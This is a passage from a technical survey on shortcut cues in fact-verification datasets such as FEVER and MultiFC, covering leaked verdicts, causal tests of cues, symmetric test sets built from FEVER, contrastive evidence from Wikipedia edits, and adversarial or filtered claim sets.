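How the researcher prepares the text also affects the list. "Incapable being" was presumably "incapable of being" before short words were removed. Park and colleagues repeated the count on FEVER, and "is only" and "only a" ranked highest for refuted claims. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) reports a third count, in which "did not" ranked first in the training set and "is only" ranked first in the development set, with seven phrases in the top ten for both. An annotator can falsify a true claim with "only" by writing, for example, that a singer who also acts is only a singer. Because "only" is not an ordinary negation, balancing a test set for "not" and "never" would leave it in place.

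These phrases also appear in other datasets. *DialFact* (2021), which contains conversational claims, reports that "did not", "does not" and "only one" predicted the label more strongly in claims written by crowd workers than in claims generated by a model. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* reports that the Czech words for "is not" and "only" were among the 20 strongest cues in a machine-translated version of FEVER, but that too few claims contained them to affect the dataset much.

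The claims in *Fool Me Twice* come from a game in which players try to mislead each other. The lists of top bigrams for refuted claims in its training and development sets have no phrases in common, and several on the development list, such as "pope innocent" and "statue of", only reflect the topics that players wrote about. A claim-only model still scored 61.9% on a choice between two labels, compared with 79.1% on FEVER. If the two labels are about equally common, that is better than chance, so the claims still contain clues to the label that the bigram lists don't show.

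Even an incomplete list of phrases that give the label away is useful. Schuster and colleagues used theirs to reweight the training claims so that the phrases no longer predicted a label. The list also shows which words a debiased test set has to balance.

### Cues that phrase counts miss

Some cues depend on the evidence as well as the claim, so counting phrases in claims can't reveal them. The best known is the word overlap between the two texts. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports that this overlap in FEVER is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for claims labelled "not enough info". A model could exploit this by answering "supported" whenever the claim and evidence share most of their words. It would then accept the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network based on a sentence that describes it as a Spanish-language television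 network.

Some word overlap between a claim and its evidence is unavoidable because a sentence that supports a claim tends to use the same words. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes an attempt to reduce it by asking annotators not to copy exact phrases from the evidence. In the resulting dataset, as in FEVER, supported claims still overlapped slightly more with their evidence than refuted ones did. A researcher can check for this cue by computing the overlap for every claim-evidence pair and testing how well a model predicts the label from that number alone.

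A bigram count can find frequent names that are associated with a label. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) reports that "barack obama" was strongly associated with false claims in the pre-2015 part of MultiFC, as were "bill gates" and "donald trump" in a second dataset, Constraint. But the count treats every name as a separate phrase, so it can miss a strong cue formed by hundreds of people who each appear only a few times. These associations also go out of date. A president attracts false stories while in office, and a model trained in those years will remain biased toward labeling claims about him false after he leaves.

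The cue can also be outside the text. *FEVEROUS* reports that evidence was slightly more likely to support its claim if it was the first item on its Wikipedia page. Counting words would not have detected this association, which was weak (0.14 on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect).

### Verdicts leaked into the evidence

For claims from fact-checking websites, the strongest cue can be the verdict itself, leaked through the evidence. Hansen and colleagues had excluded search results from the website that published each fact-check, but other websites check the same claims or repeat the verdict. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych studied these leaks in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022). One claim in MultiFC is that Google Earth found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, and its evidence includes a snippet from the website Truth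 or Fiction that calls the story a hoax. Another claim, about the singer Merle Haggard's will, comes with a Pinterest page that mentions "fake news reports" about it.

Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC's evidence for the web addresses of 19 fact-checking sites and for telltale words such as "hoax", "debunk" and "rumor". They found at least one match for 69.7% of the dataset's false or misleading claims. They read the matching snippets for 100 of these claims and found that 97 had leaked evidence. In a sample of 100 claims with no match, 32 had leaked evidence that the search had missed. Combining these figures gives an estimate that about 77% of the dataset's false or misleading claims have leaked evidence.

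To measure how leaks affect a model, they trained BERT on the snippets alone and split the test claims by whether the search had found a leak. On claims from PolitiFact, which uses six labels, macro-F1 was 59.7 with leaks and 22.1 without. Adding the claim to the input made little difference (59.7 and 25.6).

Claims with leaked verdicts might simply be easier to label, so Glockner and colleagues tested the evidence-only model twice on each of the 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both snippets with leaked verdicts and snippets without them. The model labelled 57.6% of the claims correctly from the leaked snippets and 25.8% from the others. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 20% (calculated), and a claim-only model was correct for about 29% (calculated from its results on each label). On these claims, the evidence-only model therefore outperformed the claim-only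 model only when it had leaked verdicts.

The results on Snopes are less clear. In the same comparison on 481 claims, accuracy was 71.9% with leaked snippets and 60.5% without, but macro-F1 hardly changed (25.8 and 26.0). About 73% of these claims are labelled "false", so always answering "false" would have been more accurate than the model in both conditions. Leaked snippets seem mainly to have made the model answer "false" more often, which is usually right on Snopes.

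A fact-checking system is most useful for new claims, which have no published verdict to leak. But deleting the leaked snippets would not leave a sound dataset, because there is often no evidence against a claim until fact-checkers investigate it. In the sample of claims where the search had found nothing, 68 had no leak, and only five of those had any evidence against the claim. For example, until somebody claimed that COVID-19 vaccines would require killing half a million sharks, nobody had published a statement that they would not.

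### Testing whether a model uses a cue

These counts describe the dataset, but they don't measure whether a particular model depends on a cue. The direct way to test that is to change the cue, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the prediction changes.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue by removing or adding it without changing the claim's correct label. Deleting "not" from a refuted claim usually makes it true, so the model should change its answer. FEVER's claim "Southpaw hasn't been released yet" could instead become "Southpaw is still awaiting release", which evidence of a 2015 release also refutes. If the model becomes much less confident that the claim is refuted, it was relying on the negative wording. Researchers can also add the cue by changing "Southpaw came out in 2015" to "Southpaw did not come out until 2015". Both claims are supported,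 so a model that labels only the first as supported has reacted to "did not".

Editing thousands of examples by hand is slow, and somebody has to think of the cues first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both jobs. GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might be cues. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. This produced 625 candidates from MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

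The code then runs on all 5,000 examples. A pattern passes only if it is significantly associated with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. Repeating the test rules out coincidences, but it can't distinguish a cue from a sound rule, for the same reason that FEVER's development set can't. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, precision and frequency.

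The next step screened the patterns using the trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, and the training examples in which a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A pattern passed if a model gave the pattern's usual label more often in these examples than in examples without the pattern. All ten passed for both models. This evidence is only suggestive, because examples that share one pattern often share others.

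The last step tests whether a pattern causes the model to favor a label. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the two sentences. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the label still holds. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the probability the model gives to the pattern's usual label before and after the edit. They count a pattern as causal if this probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

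Nine of the ten patterns were causal for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall in points | Causal for BERT | Causal for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
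| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

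The pattern with by far the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof that a model need not use a cue just because it is strongly associated with a label. The general point is right, but this pattern is weak support for it, and "not shown to be causal" would be more accurate than "not causal". The pattern is so rare that they had only 27 usable pairs, and they calculate that a test of that size would detect an effect like the one observed only about a third of the time. The average fall they report, 7.4 points, is nearly as large as the one for negation words, which they confirmed with 421 pairs.

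The difference between the models is better evidence. Three patterns that affected BERT had no significant effect on RoBERTa in any of three training runs, even though both models learned from the same data and all three patterns passed the screening for both. The pattern in the fourth row of the table produced almost no change in the test on RoBERTa.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where patterns such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent" easily passed the statistical tests. They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns, and none was causal for BERT. They explain that such words are part of what the task measures, so the assumption that no single word should predict the label doesn't apply. BERT's answers may also have stayed the same because an edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive will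 usually add some other word of praise.

Letting a language model propose the patterns revealed cues that word counts had missed. In a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults. The method's ten patterns included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and removing them made both models much less likely to call a comment toxic. A complete run on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in language-model fees.

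Each fall in accuracy is an upper limit on the effect of the removed pattern, because the rewriting model also removes patterns that occur with it and can't keep everything else constant. This matters most for word overlap, where removing the pattern means rewording much of the sentence. A human reviewer found that the label still held in 45 of 50 edited MultiNLI pairs, with errors such as weakening "never" to "rarely". The method can only find patterns that can be written as a true-or-false test on the text, so it misses cues such as one spread across a whole writing style.

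Ravuru and Srivastava did not test claim verification. Two of the cues they confirmed for both models, word overlap and negation, are also well documented in FEVER, and the same edits would work on a claim and its evidence. The results for RoBERTa are a reason to run the test on each new verifier instead of assuming that it uses every cue in its training data.

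## Building a symmetric test set

Balancing a test set for one give-away phrase leaves every other cue in place. Schuster and colleagues instead built a symmetric test set, in which every claim and every evidence sentence appears equally often with each label. This removes every cue found only in the claim or only in the evidence, without anyone having to list them first.

### From one pair to four

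The method starts with a FEVER claim and its evidence sentence, a pair labeled "supported" or "refuted". A person writes a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two more pairs, both with the opposite label.

The table shows all four pairs for one of the examples that Schuster and colleagues published.

| Pair | Claim | Label | Evidence |
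|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Refuted | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. |
| Written | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Refuted | He played for the Giants and no other team. |
| Crossed | Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Supported | He played for the Giants and no other team. |
| Crossed | Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supported | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. |

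A program that labels claims containing "did not" as "refuted" and all others as "supported" gets the original pair and the last pair right and the other two wrong, so it scores 50%. A model that uses only what it learned about Johnson's career in training, and not the evidence, gives the same four answers and so gets the same score.

Writing the new claim and evidence is hard because each must have the right relation to two other texts. The new evidence must refute the new claim and support the original one. A sentence about Johnson's childhood would do neither, so both pairs would be labeled "not enough info".

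Changing only the evidence would take less work. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) does this on FEVER, keeping each claim fixed and swapping its evidence to see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. This exposes a model that relies on the claim's wording. But if each evidence sentence appears with only one label, a model could still predict the label from the evidence's wording alone. The symmetric design prevents this by adding a second claim, so that each evidence sentence appears with both labels.

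### Why a model that sees one text scores 50%

Call the original claim and evidence c₁ and e₁, and the new ones c₂ and e₂. If the original pair has the label L, and L′ is the opposite label, the group looks like this:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | L | L′ |
| c₂ | L′ | L |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Suppose an n-gram w occurs k times in c₁. Since c₁ appears in one supported pair and one refuted pair, it adds k occurrences of w to the count for each label. The same is true of c₂ and of the claims in every other group, so the totals for the two labels are equal:

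p(l|w) = count(w,l) / count(w) = 1/2

The same argument applied to the columns gives 1/2 for any n-gram in the evidence. It also works for a sentence's length or topic, because it doesn't depend on what w is.

A claim-only model always scores 50% on the symmetric set. It gives the same answer to both pairs that contain c₁, and because one pair is supported and the other refuted, exactly one answer is right. The same is true for c₂, so the model gets two out of four right in every group. An evidence-only model scores 50% by the same reasoning. Neither the model's size nor its parametric knowledge changes this result, provided it applies that knowledge to only one of the texts.

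The result holds only if the model always answers "supported" or "refuted", because "not enough info" is always wrong on this set and would lower the score. The model must also give the same answer every time for the same text. A model that answers partly at random scores 50% on average, but may score slightly more or less in a single run.

The groups must also be complete. Without the original pairs, a claim-only model that would have been right about an original gets only one of the three new pairs right, so its score can be well below 50%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that TinyBERT, a deliberately weak model, scored 43.1% on the symmetric test. TinyBERT was given both the claim and the evidence, so it could have scored this low even on complete groups, but the score is a good reason to check whether the test file includes the originals.

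### The 2019 set and its checks

Schuster and colleagues began with 239 pairs from FEVER, 99 supported and 140 refuted. They expanded each into a group of four, for a total of 956 pairs. Each group has two supported and two refuted pairs, so the full set works out to 478 of each, despite the surplus of refuted pairs among the originals.

They then asked two people to label a random sample of 285 pairs, about 30% of the set. The annotators could choose "not enough info" as well as the two labels in the set, and they flagged ungrammatical sentences. They agreed with the set's labels in 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and reported typing or small grammatical errors in 2%. The kappa adds little to the 94%, because guessing between two equally common labels would produce agreement half the time, and (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

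If the sample is typical, the annotators would dispute about 57 of the 956 labels. The published examples may explain some of these disputes. In one crossed pair, the claim "Tim Roth is an American actor" is labeled "refuted" by evidence that he is an English actor and director. Under FEVER's own guidelines, the label would be "not enough info", as it is for the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

The example Schuster and colleagues use to illustrate the method has a similar fault. They pair the claim that Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15 with evidence that he belonged to a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles. The method labels this pair "supported", although the evidence mentions neither Cuba nor his age. Crossed pairs are probably more prone to such faults than the others, because their labels follow from the construction and nobody wrote the two texts to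 go together.

A claim-only model still scores 50% when some labels are wrong, because the proof depends only on the labels in the file. Wrong labels do lower the score of a careful verifier: one that always agreed with the annotators would score about 94%, so small differences between models near that level would mean little.

### The later release

In the data's documentation, Schuster, Shah and colleagues call the 2019 set version 0.1 and describe a version 0.2 with new cases. Version 0.2 has 708 development pairs for adjusting a model's settings and 712 test pairs for measuring its accuracy. *ProoFVer* (2021), which describes a verifier that justifies its answers with logical proofs, also uses the development pairs for training. A model trained this way has seen how the set's writers tend to phrase a contrary fact, so its test score is not comparable with that of a model trained only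 on FEVER.

The sizes fit complete groups of four, since 708 is 4 × 177 and 712 is 4 × 178, which would make 355 groups in all. But this is weak evidence, because two unrelated numbers would both be multiples of four one time in 16. The identifiers in the file allow a proper check. An original pair keeps its FEVER number, and the new pairs have the same number with a suffix that ends in 2, 3 or 4. A researcher can remove the suffixes, sort the pairs into groups and confirm three things about each group:

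- It has four pairs, made from two claims and two evidence sentences.
- The two pairs that share a claim have opposite labels.
- The two pairs that share an evidence sentence have opposite labels.

The proof applies only if every group passes. The 2019 file needs the same check, because its name, "fever_symmetric_generated", suggests that it leaves out the originals. The name comes from a link in the copy of the documentation kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Without the originals, the file would have 717 pairs, three-quarters of the full 956.

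An experiment in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (Konior, Quemy and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the groups are not intact. The researchers used the symmetric set as a negative control, on which their claim-only methods should do no better than chance. Their version had 316 claims with one label each, a number that matches neither release. They wrote that Schuster and colleagues had published no index of the pairs, so they looked for claims with similar wording and opposite labels instead of using the identifiers. They found 114 such pairs, which left 88 claims without a partner. With other similarity thresholds, between 168 and 292 of the 316 claims were in pairs.

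Konior and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5. Two simple claim-only classifiers that used BERT's representations of the claims scored 0.425 and 0.402, significantly worse than chance. The reason was cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. A claim and its partner were in different parts about four times out of five, so the classifier had usually learned the opposite label from an almost identical claim and predicted that label. On claims with a partner, the two classifiers scored 0.357 and 0.332. On the 88 claims without one, they scored 0.601 and 0.594, which suggests that a claim-only model can still find some signal when each claim has only one label.

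A claim-only classifier scores exactly 50% accuracy if each claim appears with both labels and each group stays together. Anyone who splits a symmetric set for training or cross-validation should therefore split it by group.

### Design choices and their consequences

Schuster and colleagues left out "not enough info" because such cases are easy to generate. Single pairs are easy, since any claim can be paired with an unrelated sentence, but making the third label symmetric is much harder. If a group gained one extra sentence that settled neither claim, that sentence would always be labelled "not enough info", and an evidence-only model could learn to recognise it. For each text to appear once with each label, a group needs at least three claims and three evidence sentences, so the writer would have to get nine relations right instead of four.

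Because of this omission, the test can't detect a model that confuses missing information with refutation. The set also covers only claims that a single evidence sentence can settle, as *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) points out, so it doesn't test whether a model can combine facts from several sentences.

The choice of originals is harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues drew them at random from the pairs that the 2018 system NSMN had labelled correctly. They explain that they wanted to measure how much accuracy fell on the new pairs, not to make the test as hard as possible for NSMN. As a result, NSMN gets a perfect score on the originals, which make up a quarter of the complete set, while other models can get some of them wrong.

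The selection may also make the new pairs harder. If NSMN got some of its answers right because of give-away phrases, the originals contain more claims whose phrases suggest the right label than a random sample of FEVER would. Each of these claims appears only once in the three new pairs made from it, with the opposite label. A model that relies on the same phrases as NSMN would therefore probably do worse on the new pairs than if the originals had been chosen at random. A claim-only model still scores exactly 50% on the complete set, however the originals were chosen.

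The design also makes much of the evidence false. In one example Magic Johnson spends his career with the Giants, and in another Aristotle never visits Athens. Schuster and colleagues justify this with their example of the tennis player Simona Halep, in which a verifier must change its answer when the evidence changes. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* similarly treats an altered evidence sentence as a stand-in for an updated Wikipedia page. The comparison suits an athlete's record better than Aristotle's biography, which nobody will update in this way.

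The definition of claim verification allows false evidence, but such evidence makes low scores harder to interpret. A model may give the wrong answer because of the phrase "did not", or because it learned in training that Johnson played for the Lakers and relies on that instead of the new evidence. The Magic Johnson example can't separate the two explanations, since both lead to the same answers.

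The symmetric test set is small because people have to write its new examples by hand. Each group needs one new claim and one new evidence sentence, so the 2019 set required 478 new texts. At the same rate, covering every supported and refuted claim in FEVER's training data would take 219,620. Schuster and colleagues judged it too expensive to build a large symmetric dataset for training, but later projects have found cheaper ways to produce contrastive pairs. The small size also makes scores less stable. Schuster and colleagues report in the documentation that results varied between runs, so they trained each model five times and averaged the scores.

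Language models can now do some of the writing, but people still have to check it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes evidence altered with the help of GPT-4o, for example by changing the location of American air strikes from Yemen to Oman. Three annotators checked each of 100 altered texts. The intended label was right for 90% of the texts with a changed name or similar detail and for 86% of those whose meaning had changed in some other way. The average of 88% is lower than the 94% for the 2019 set, but the annotators had different instructions and both samples were small. The task was also easier than building a symmetric set, which needs a new claim as well as new evidence.

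### Cues that symmetry leaves in place

The proof covers only models that use one text, not crude rules that use both. One such rule answers "refuted" if exactly one of the two texts contains a negative word and "supported" otherwise. In the Magic Johnson group, the original claim contains "not" and the new evidence contains "no", so the rule labels all four pairs correctly without using the words "Lakers" or "Giants".

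Schuster and colleagues published four complete examples in one table, which make 16 pairs after crossing. By my count, the negation rule gets 12 of them right: all four for Magic Johnson, all four for Aristotle, and two each for Tim Roth and the television network Telemundo, whose groups contain no negative words. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with the 50% that any claim-only model would score on these pairs.

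The reason is easy to see from the two-by-two table. If one claim in a group has a negative word and the other does not, and the same is true of the evidence, then the rule's answer changes whenever either text changes. So does the correct label. The rule is therefore right on all four pairs or wrong on all four. If the two claims don't differ in this way, or the two evidence sentences don't, the rule depends on one text at most and gets two right. The accuracy of the rule on a complete set is

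50% + ½ × (share of groups all right − share of groups all wrong)

In the published examples, the rule is right on every pair in half of the groups and wrong on every pair in none, for an accuracy of 75%. The rule is likely to be right on a whole group more often than it is wrong on one, because people tend to write negative evidence to support a negative claim.

Small wording choices can remove the cue. On Schuster and colleagues' slides, the new evidence for Magic Johnson is "He spent his entire career playing for the Giants", which has no negative word. With that sentence, the rule gets only two of the four pairs right, and its total falls from 12 to 10 out of 16.

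The published examples probably exaggerate how much negation helps on the whole set. Konior and colleagues found explicit negation in 22 of their 316 claims (7%), compared with two of the eight claims in the table. Most of the contrary claims they looked at changed a noun or a date, such as 1971 to 1991. If the 316 claims formed 158 complete groups, the negation rule could be completely right on at most 22 of them, which works out to a maximum accuracy of about 57%.

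Changing a noun or a date leaves a different cue, the word overlap between claim and evidence. The supporting evidence contains five of the six words in the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor", while the refuting evidence contains four because it lacks "English". A rule that labels a pair "supported" when the evidence contains more than three quarters of the claim's words, and "refuted" otherwise, is correct on all eight pairs for Tim Roth and Telemundo. It labels all eight pairs for Aristotle and Magic Johnson "refuted", which is correct for four of them, so it also scores 12 out of 16.

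The two rules make different mistakes. A program gets 14 of the 16 pairs right if it uses the negation rule when either text has a negative word and the overlap rule otherwise. The threshold of three quarters was chosen to fit these examples, so the program would probably do worse on the rest of the set. Still, a model can label most of these pairs correctly by counting shared words and detecting negative words, without checking whether the evidence supports the claim.

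A model with enough parametric knowledge could take a less obvious shortcut. In each of the four published groups, one claim is true of the world and the other false, and the same goes for the evidence. The label is "supported" when both texts are true or both are false, and "refuted" when only one is true. A model could check each text separately against its parametric knowledge and label all 16 pairs correctly by whether the two results match, without using the evidence to verify the claim. This strategy would have been far-fetched for the models of 2019, but it is more feasible for a large language model trained on many texts about Magic Johnson and Aristotle. Replacing famous subjects with invented ones would block it, because the model would have no stored facts about them.

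## Other ways to build a debiased test set

In a symmetric test set, neither the claim nor the evidence is enough on its own to predict the label. But people have to write half of the texts, and the sets released so far contain only a few hundred groups. Other methods weaken that guarantee to provide more examples, use more realistic evidence or require less writing.

### Contrastive evidence from Wikipedia's edit history

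Wikipedia editors constantly produce pairs of sentences that are nearly identical but state different facts. In the article on Beaverton, Oregon, an editor changed the estimated population from 86,205 to 91,757 and left the rest of the sentence alone. The old sentence refutes the claim that more than 90,000 people live in Beaverton and the new one supports it, which makes the two sentences a contrastive pair of evidence texts.

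*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* describes VitaminC, a large dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built from edits to English Wikipedia. They collected about 200 million article revisions. Many edits only correct grammar or formatting, so they trained a BERT model to pick out sentences whose facts had probably changed. Annotators examined 304,671 of these revised sentences and found a factual change in 107,056 (35%).

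Seventy native English speakers then wrote the claims. Where possible, they wrote two opposed claims for each revision, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. Pairing each claim with each sentence gives four pairs, the same layout as a group in the symmetric set. When the other sentence did not contradict a claim, the label for that pair was "not enough info". When an edit only added or removed a fact, the annotators wrote a single claim. The revisions yielded 325,724 pairs in all.

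These totals imply that only about half of the revisions (52%) have two claims, if every revision has at least one. Where there is a single claim, it is still balanced, because it appears once with a sentence that supports it and once with a sentence that doesn't, but the evidence is not balanced. Suppose an edit adds a film's release year and the only claim is about that year. The longer sentence then appears only with "supported" and the shorter one only with "not enough info". An evidence-only model might learn to answer "supported" whenever a sentence is detailed, and a claim-only test would not reveal this.

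The claim-only model that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained on these pairs scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported". No claim-only model could do much better, since each claim comes with two different labels.

Real revisions cover a narrow range of facts. In a sample of 100 claims from the revisions, 48% were about quantities. About 15% of all the claims from the revisions concern COVID-19. To cover facts that seldom change, the researchers added 163,180 synthetic pairs by applying the symmetric construction to FEVER's claims. In a sample of those claims, only 9% were about quantities.

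With the edit history, annotators don't have to invent a sentence that supports one claim and refutes another, and the evidence is text that somebody actually published. They still have to write as much, because one new claim yields two pairs, the same as one new text in a symmetric set.

The Beaverton claim also shows the purpose of the instruction not to copy exact phrases from the evidence. Its figure, "more than 90K", appears in neither evidence sentence, so the claim shares the same words with both, and a model can't find the label by counting shared words.

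To find out whether a model trained on FEVER reacts to such changes, the researchers gave ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, FEVER claims with the original evidence and then with contrastive evidence. It changed its verdict in only 56% of cases. A larger version of ALBERT changed its verdict in 65%. (With VitaminC added to the training data, the smaller model reached 86%.)

This measure is stricter than accuracy. A model that gives the same verdict for both evidence sentences can still be right about one of them, so a model that changes its verdict in 56% of cases can label up to 78% of the pairs correctly (56 plus half of the remaining 44). ALBERT's accuracy on the synthetic pairs, which also include newly written claims, was 79%, so most of its errors there probably came from failing to change its verdict when the evidence changed. The result doesn't show why this happened, but ALBERT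 may have relied on the claim's wording, on knowledge stored in its parameters or on the many words that the two evidence sentences share.

### Claims written to mislead

Another approach is to ask people to write claims that a verifier will get wrong. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that the FEVER organisers ran in 2019 to do this. "Builders" first submitted fact-checking systems. "Breakers" then wrote up to 1,000 new claims to make those systems fail, with equal numbers for each of the three labels. "Fixers" used half of these claims to improve the systems, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

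Breakers could try out claims on eight systems through a website, in batches of 50 twice a day. The organisers scored each breaker by potency. They subtracted each system's FEVER score from a perfect score, averaged the differences over the eight systems, and multiplied the result by the share of the breaker's claims that were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines. The FEVER score counts a "supported" or "refuted" answer only if the system also returns the right evidence. The organisers had noted in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues) that adversarial evaluations often ignore whether the examples are correct.

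The table shows how much that correction matters. The third column gives each of the three teams' potency divided by its share of correct claims.

| Breaker | Correct claims | Potency before correction | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 78.8 | 66.8 |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 68.5 | 55.8 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| Organisers' rewriting rules | 82.3% | 60.3 | 49.7 |

NbAuzDrLqg would have come first without the correction. More than a third of its claims were faulty, and even a careful verifier can be marked wrong when a claim has the wrong label.

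The competition produced hard claims. Papelo, which was seventh of the eight systems on FEVER's own test set, did best on the breakers' claims, with a weighted average FEVER score of only 37.3%. But much of the difficulty had nothing to do with give-away phrases. In one attack, CUNLP replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005", which tests arithmetic. TMLab paraphrased Wikipedia sentences using words from other texts. The systems labelled 43% of TMLab's claims correctly on average, but all their FEVER scores were zero because none of them found the right evidence. *DeSePtion* (2020), by the CUNLP team, presents the variety of the team's attacks as an advantage over rivals with higher potency. Varied attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but they make it harder to trace a low overall score to any one cause.

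The organisers reported no claim-only score for the breakers' claims, so it is unclear how well the wording of those claims predicts the label. Equal numbers of each label ensure only that a model that always gives the same answer scores about a third, and a phrase such as "4 years before" could still occur mainly with one label.

*Fool Me Twice* describes a game in which players write claims to fool other people rather than models. Google employees received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim about it, and marked the evidence that proved or refuted it. Other players then saw two claims and had two minutes to find the false one. They could ask for evidence, but each piece took 30 seconds off their time. A correct answer earned the player a point for every second left, and the claim's author received the rest of the 120 points. If the player chose wrongly, neither received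 any points.

The last rule discourages authors from writing claims that are impossible to judge or have the wrong label. The best strategy is to write a claim that players get right only after reading evidence, because a claim they can judge without it earns its author little.

A claim-only model scored 61.9% on the game's claims, compared with 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Always answering "supported" would score 51.0% on the game's claims, so the wording still added about 11 points. BERT with the correct evidence scored 78.1%, compared with 93.3% on FEVER. That is a drop of 15 points, compared with 17 for the claim-only model. Weaker cues in the game's claims could explain both drops, but so could its training set, which is less than a tenth the size of FEVER's.

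### What happens when writers aim at one model

Writers can test their claims against a model and keep only those it gets wrong, but this biases the test set against that model. Suppose two verifiers each label 80% of claims correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. On the claims that the first verifier gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second still scores 80%, even though the two are equally accurate overall. If the second scores much less than 80%, the two share some weakness, which might be reliance on a shortcut cue.

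*Fool Me Twice* appears to contain a real example of this bias in its search for evidence. While players wrote claims, the game showed them which sentences a word-matching search (TF-IDF) would retrieve and highlighted the words responsible, to encourage them to use other words. That search found 44.1% of the relevant passages for FEVER claims in its first five results, but only 21.2% for the game's claims. The drop was much smaller for a neural search that the players had not seen, from 50.4% to 42.6%. The neural search may simply be better at recognising paraphrases, but a researcher who tested only the word-matching search would have thought that evidence for the game's claims was much harder to find than it is.

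Using several targets reduces the problem. *TMLab* (2019) describes the breakers' aim as defeating most of the builders' systems, which requires a weakness that those systems share. However, the eight targets in FEVER 2.0 were not fully independent, because two of the three newly built systems reused the document search of Athene, another of the targets.

Even good adversarial tests are hard to compare. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 38 ways to attack a fact-checker through its claims. Most of the studies used FEVER or FEVER 2.0, but the field had no common framework that fixed the models, the measures and how much an attacker may change.

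### Dropping the claims that give themselves away

Filtering doesn't require anyone to write new claims. The researcher trains a claim-only model on one part of the data, runs it on the rest, and removes the claims it labels correctly. This is a version of adversarial filtering, which researchers first used for commonsense questions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes the general method as removing examples that an opposing model solves easily. It also cites AFLite, an extension designed to find and remove any unintended cue in the data.

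*Fool Me Twice* reports a single round of claim-only filtering on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims. The claim-only model solved 79.1% of them, leaving about a fifth as the "hard" part. BERT with the correct evidence scored 97.1% on the claims the claim-only model had solved and 79.3% on the hard ones.

A single round of filtering doesn't balance the cues. Of every 100 FEVER development claims containing "did not", about 90 are refuted. If a claim-only model answered "refuted" for all 100, the filter would remove those 90. "Did not" would then never occur with "refuted" in the remaining 10, so the cue would be reversed. Balancing the phrase in a two-label set would mean removing only 80 of the 90 refuted claims. The filtering model scores 0% on the claims that remain, whereas a claim-only model scores 50% on a symmetric set.

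Repeating the process with a newly trained model should catch the reversed cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering with ever stronger models would eventually leave nothing for the model to exploit. Each round also shrinks the test set.

Filtering out the claims that a claim-only model labels correctly also removes valid claims, partly because the model gets some right by chance. On a two-label test, it guesses correctly half the time even when the wording reveals nothing. If each FEVER claim revealed its label either completely or not at all, a claim-only score of 79.1% would mean that 58% of the claims reveal their labels and that the model guessed correctly on another 21%. About a quarter of the removed claims would then have no fault. This is only a rough estimate, because real cues vary in strength.

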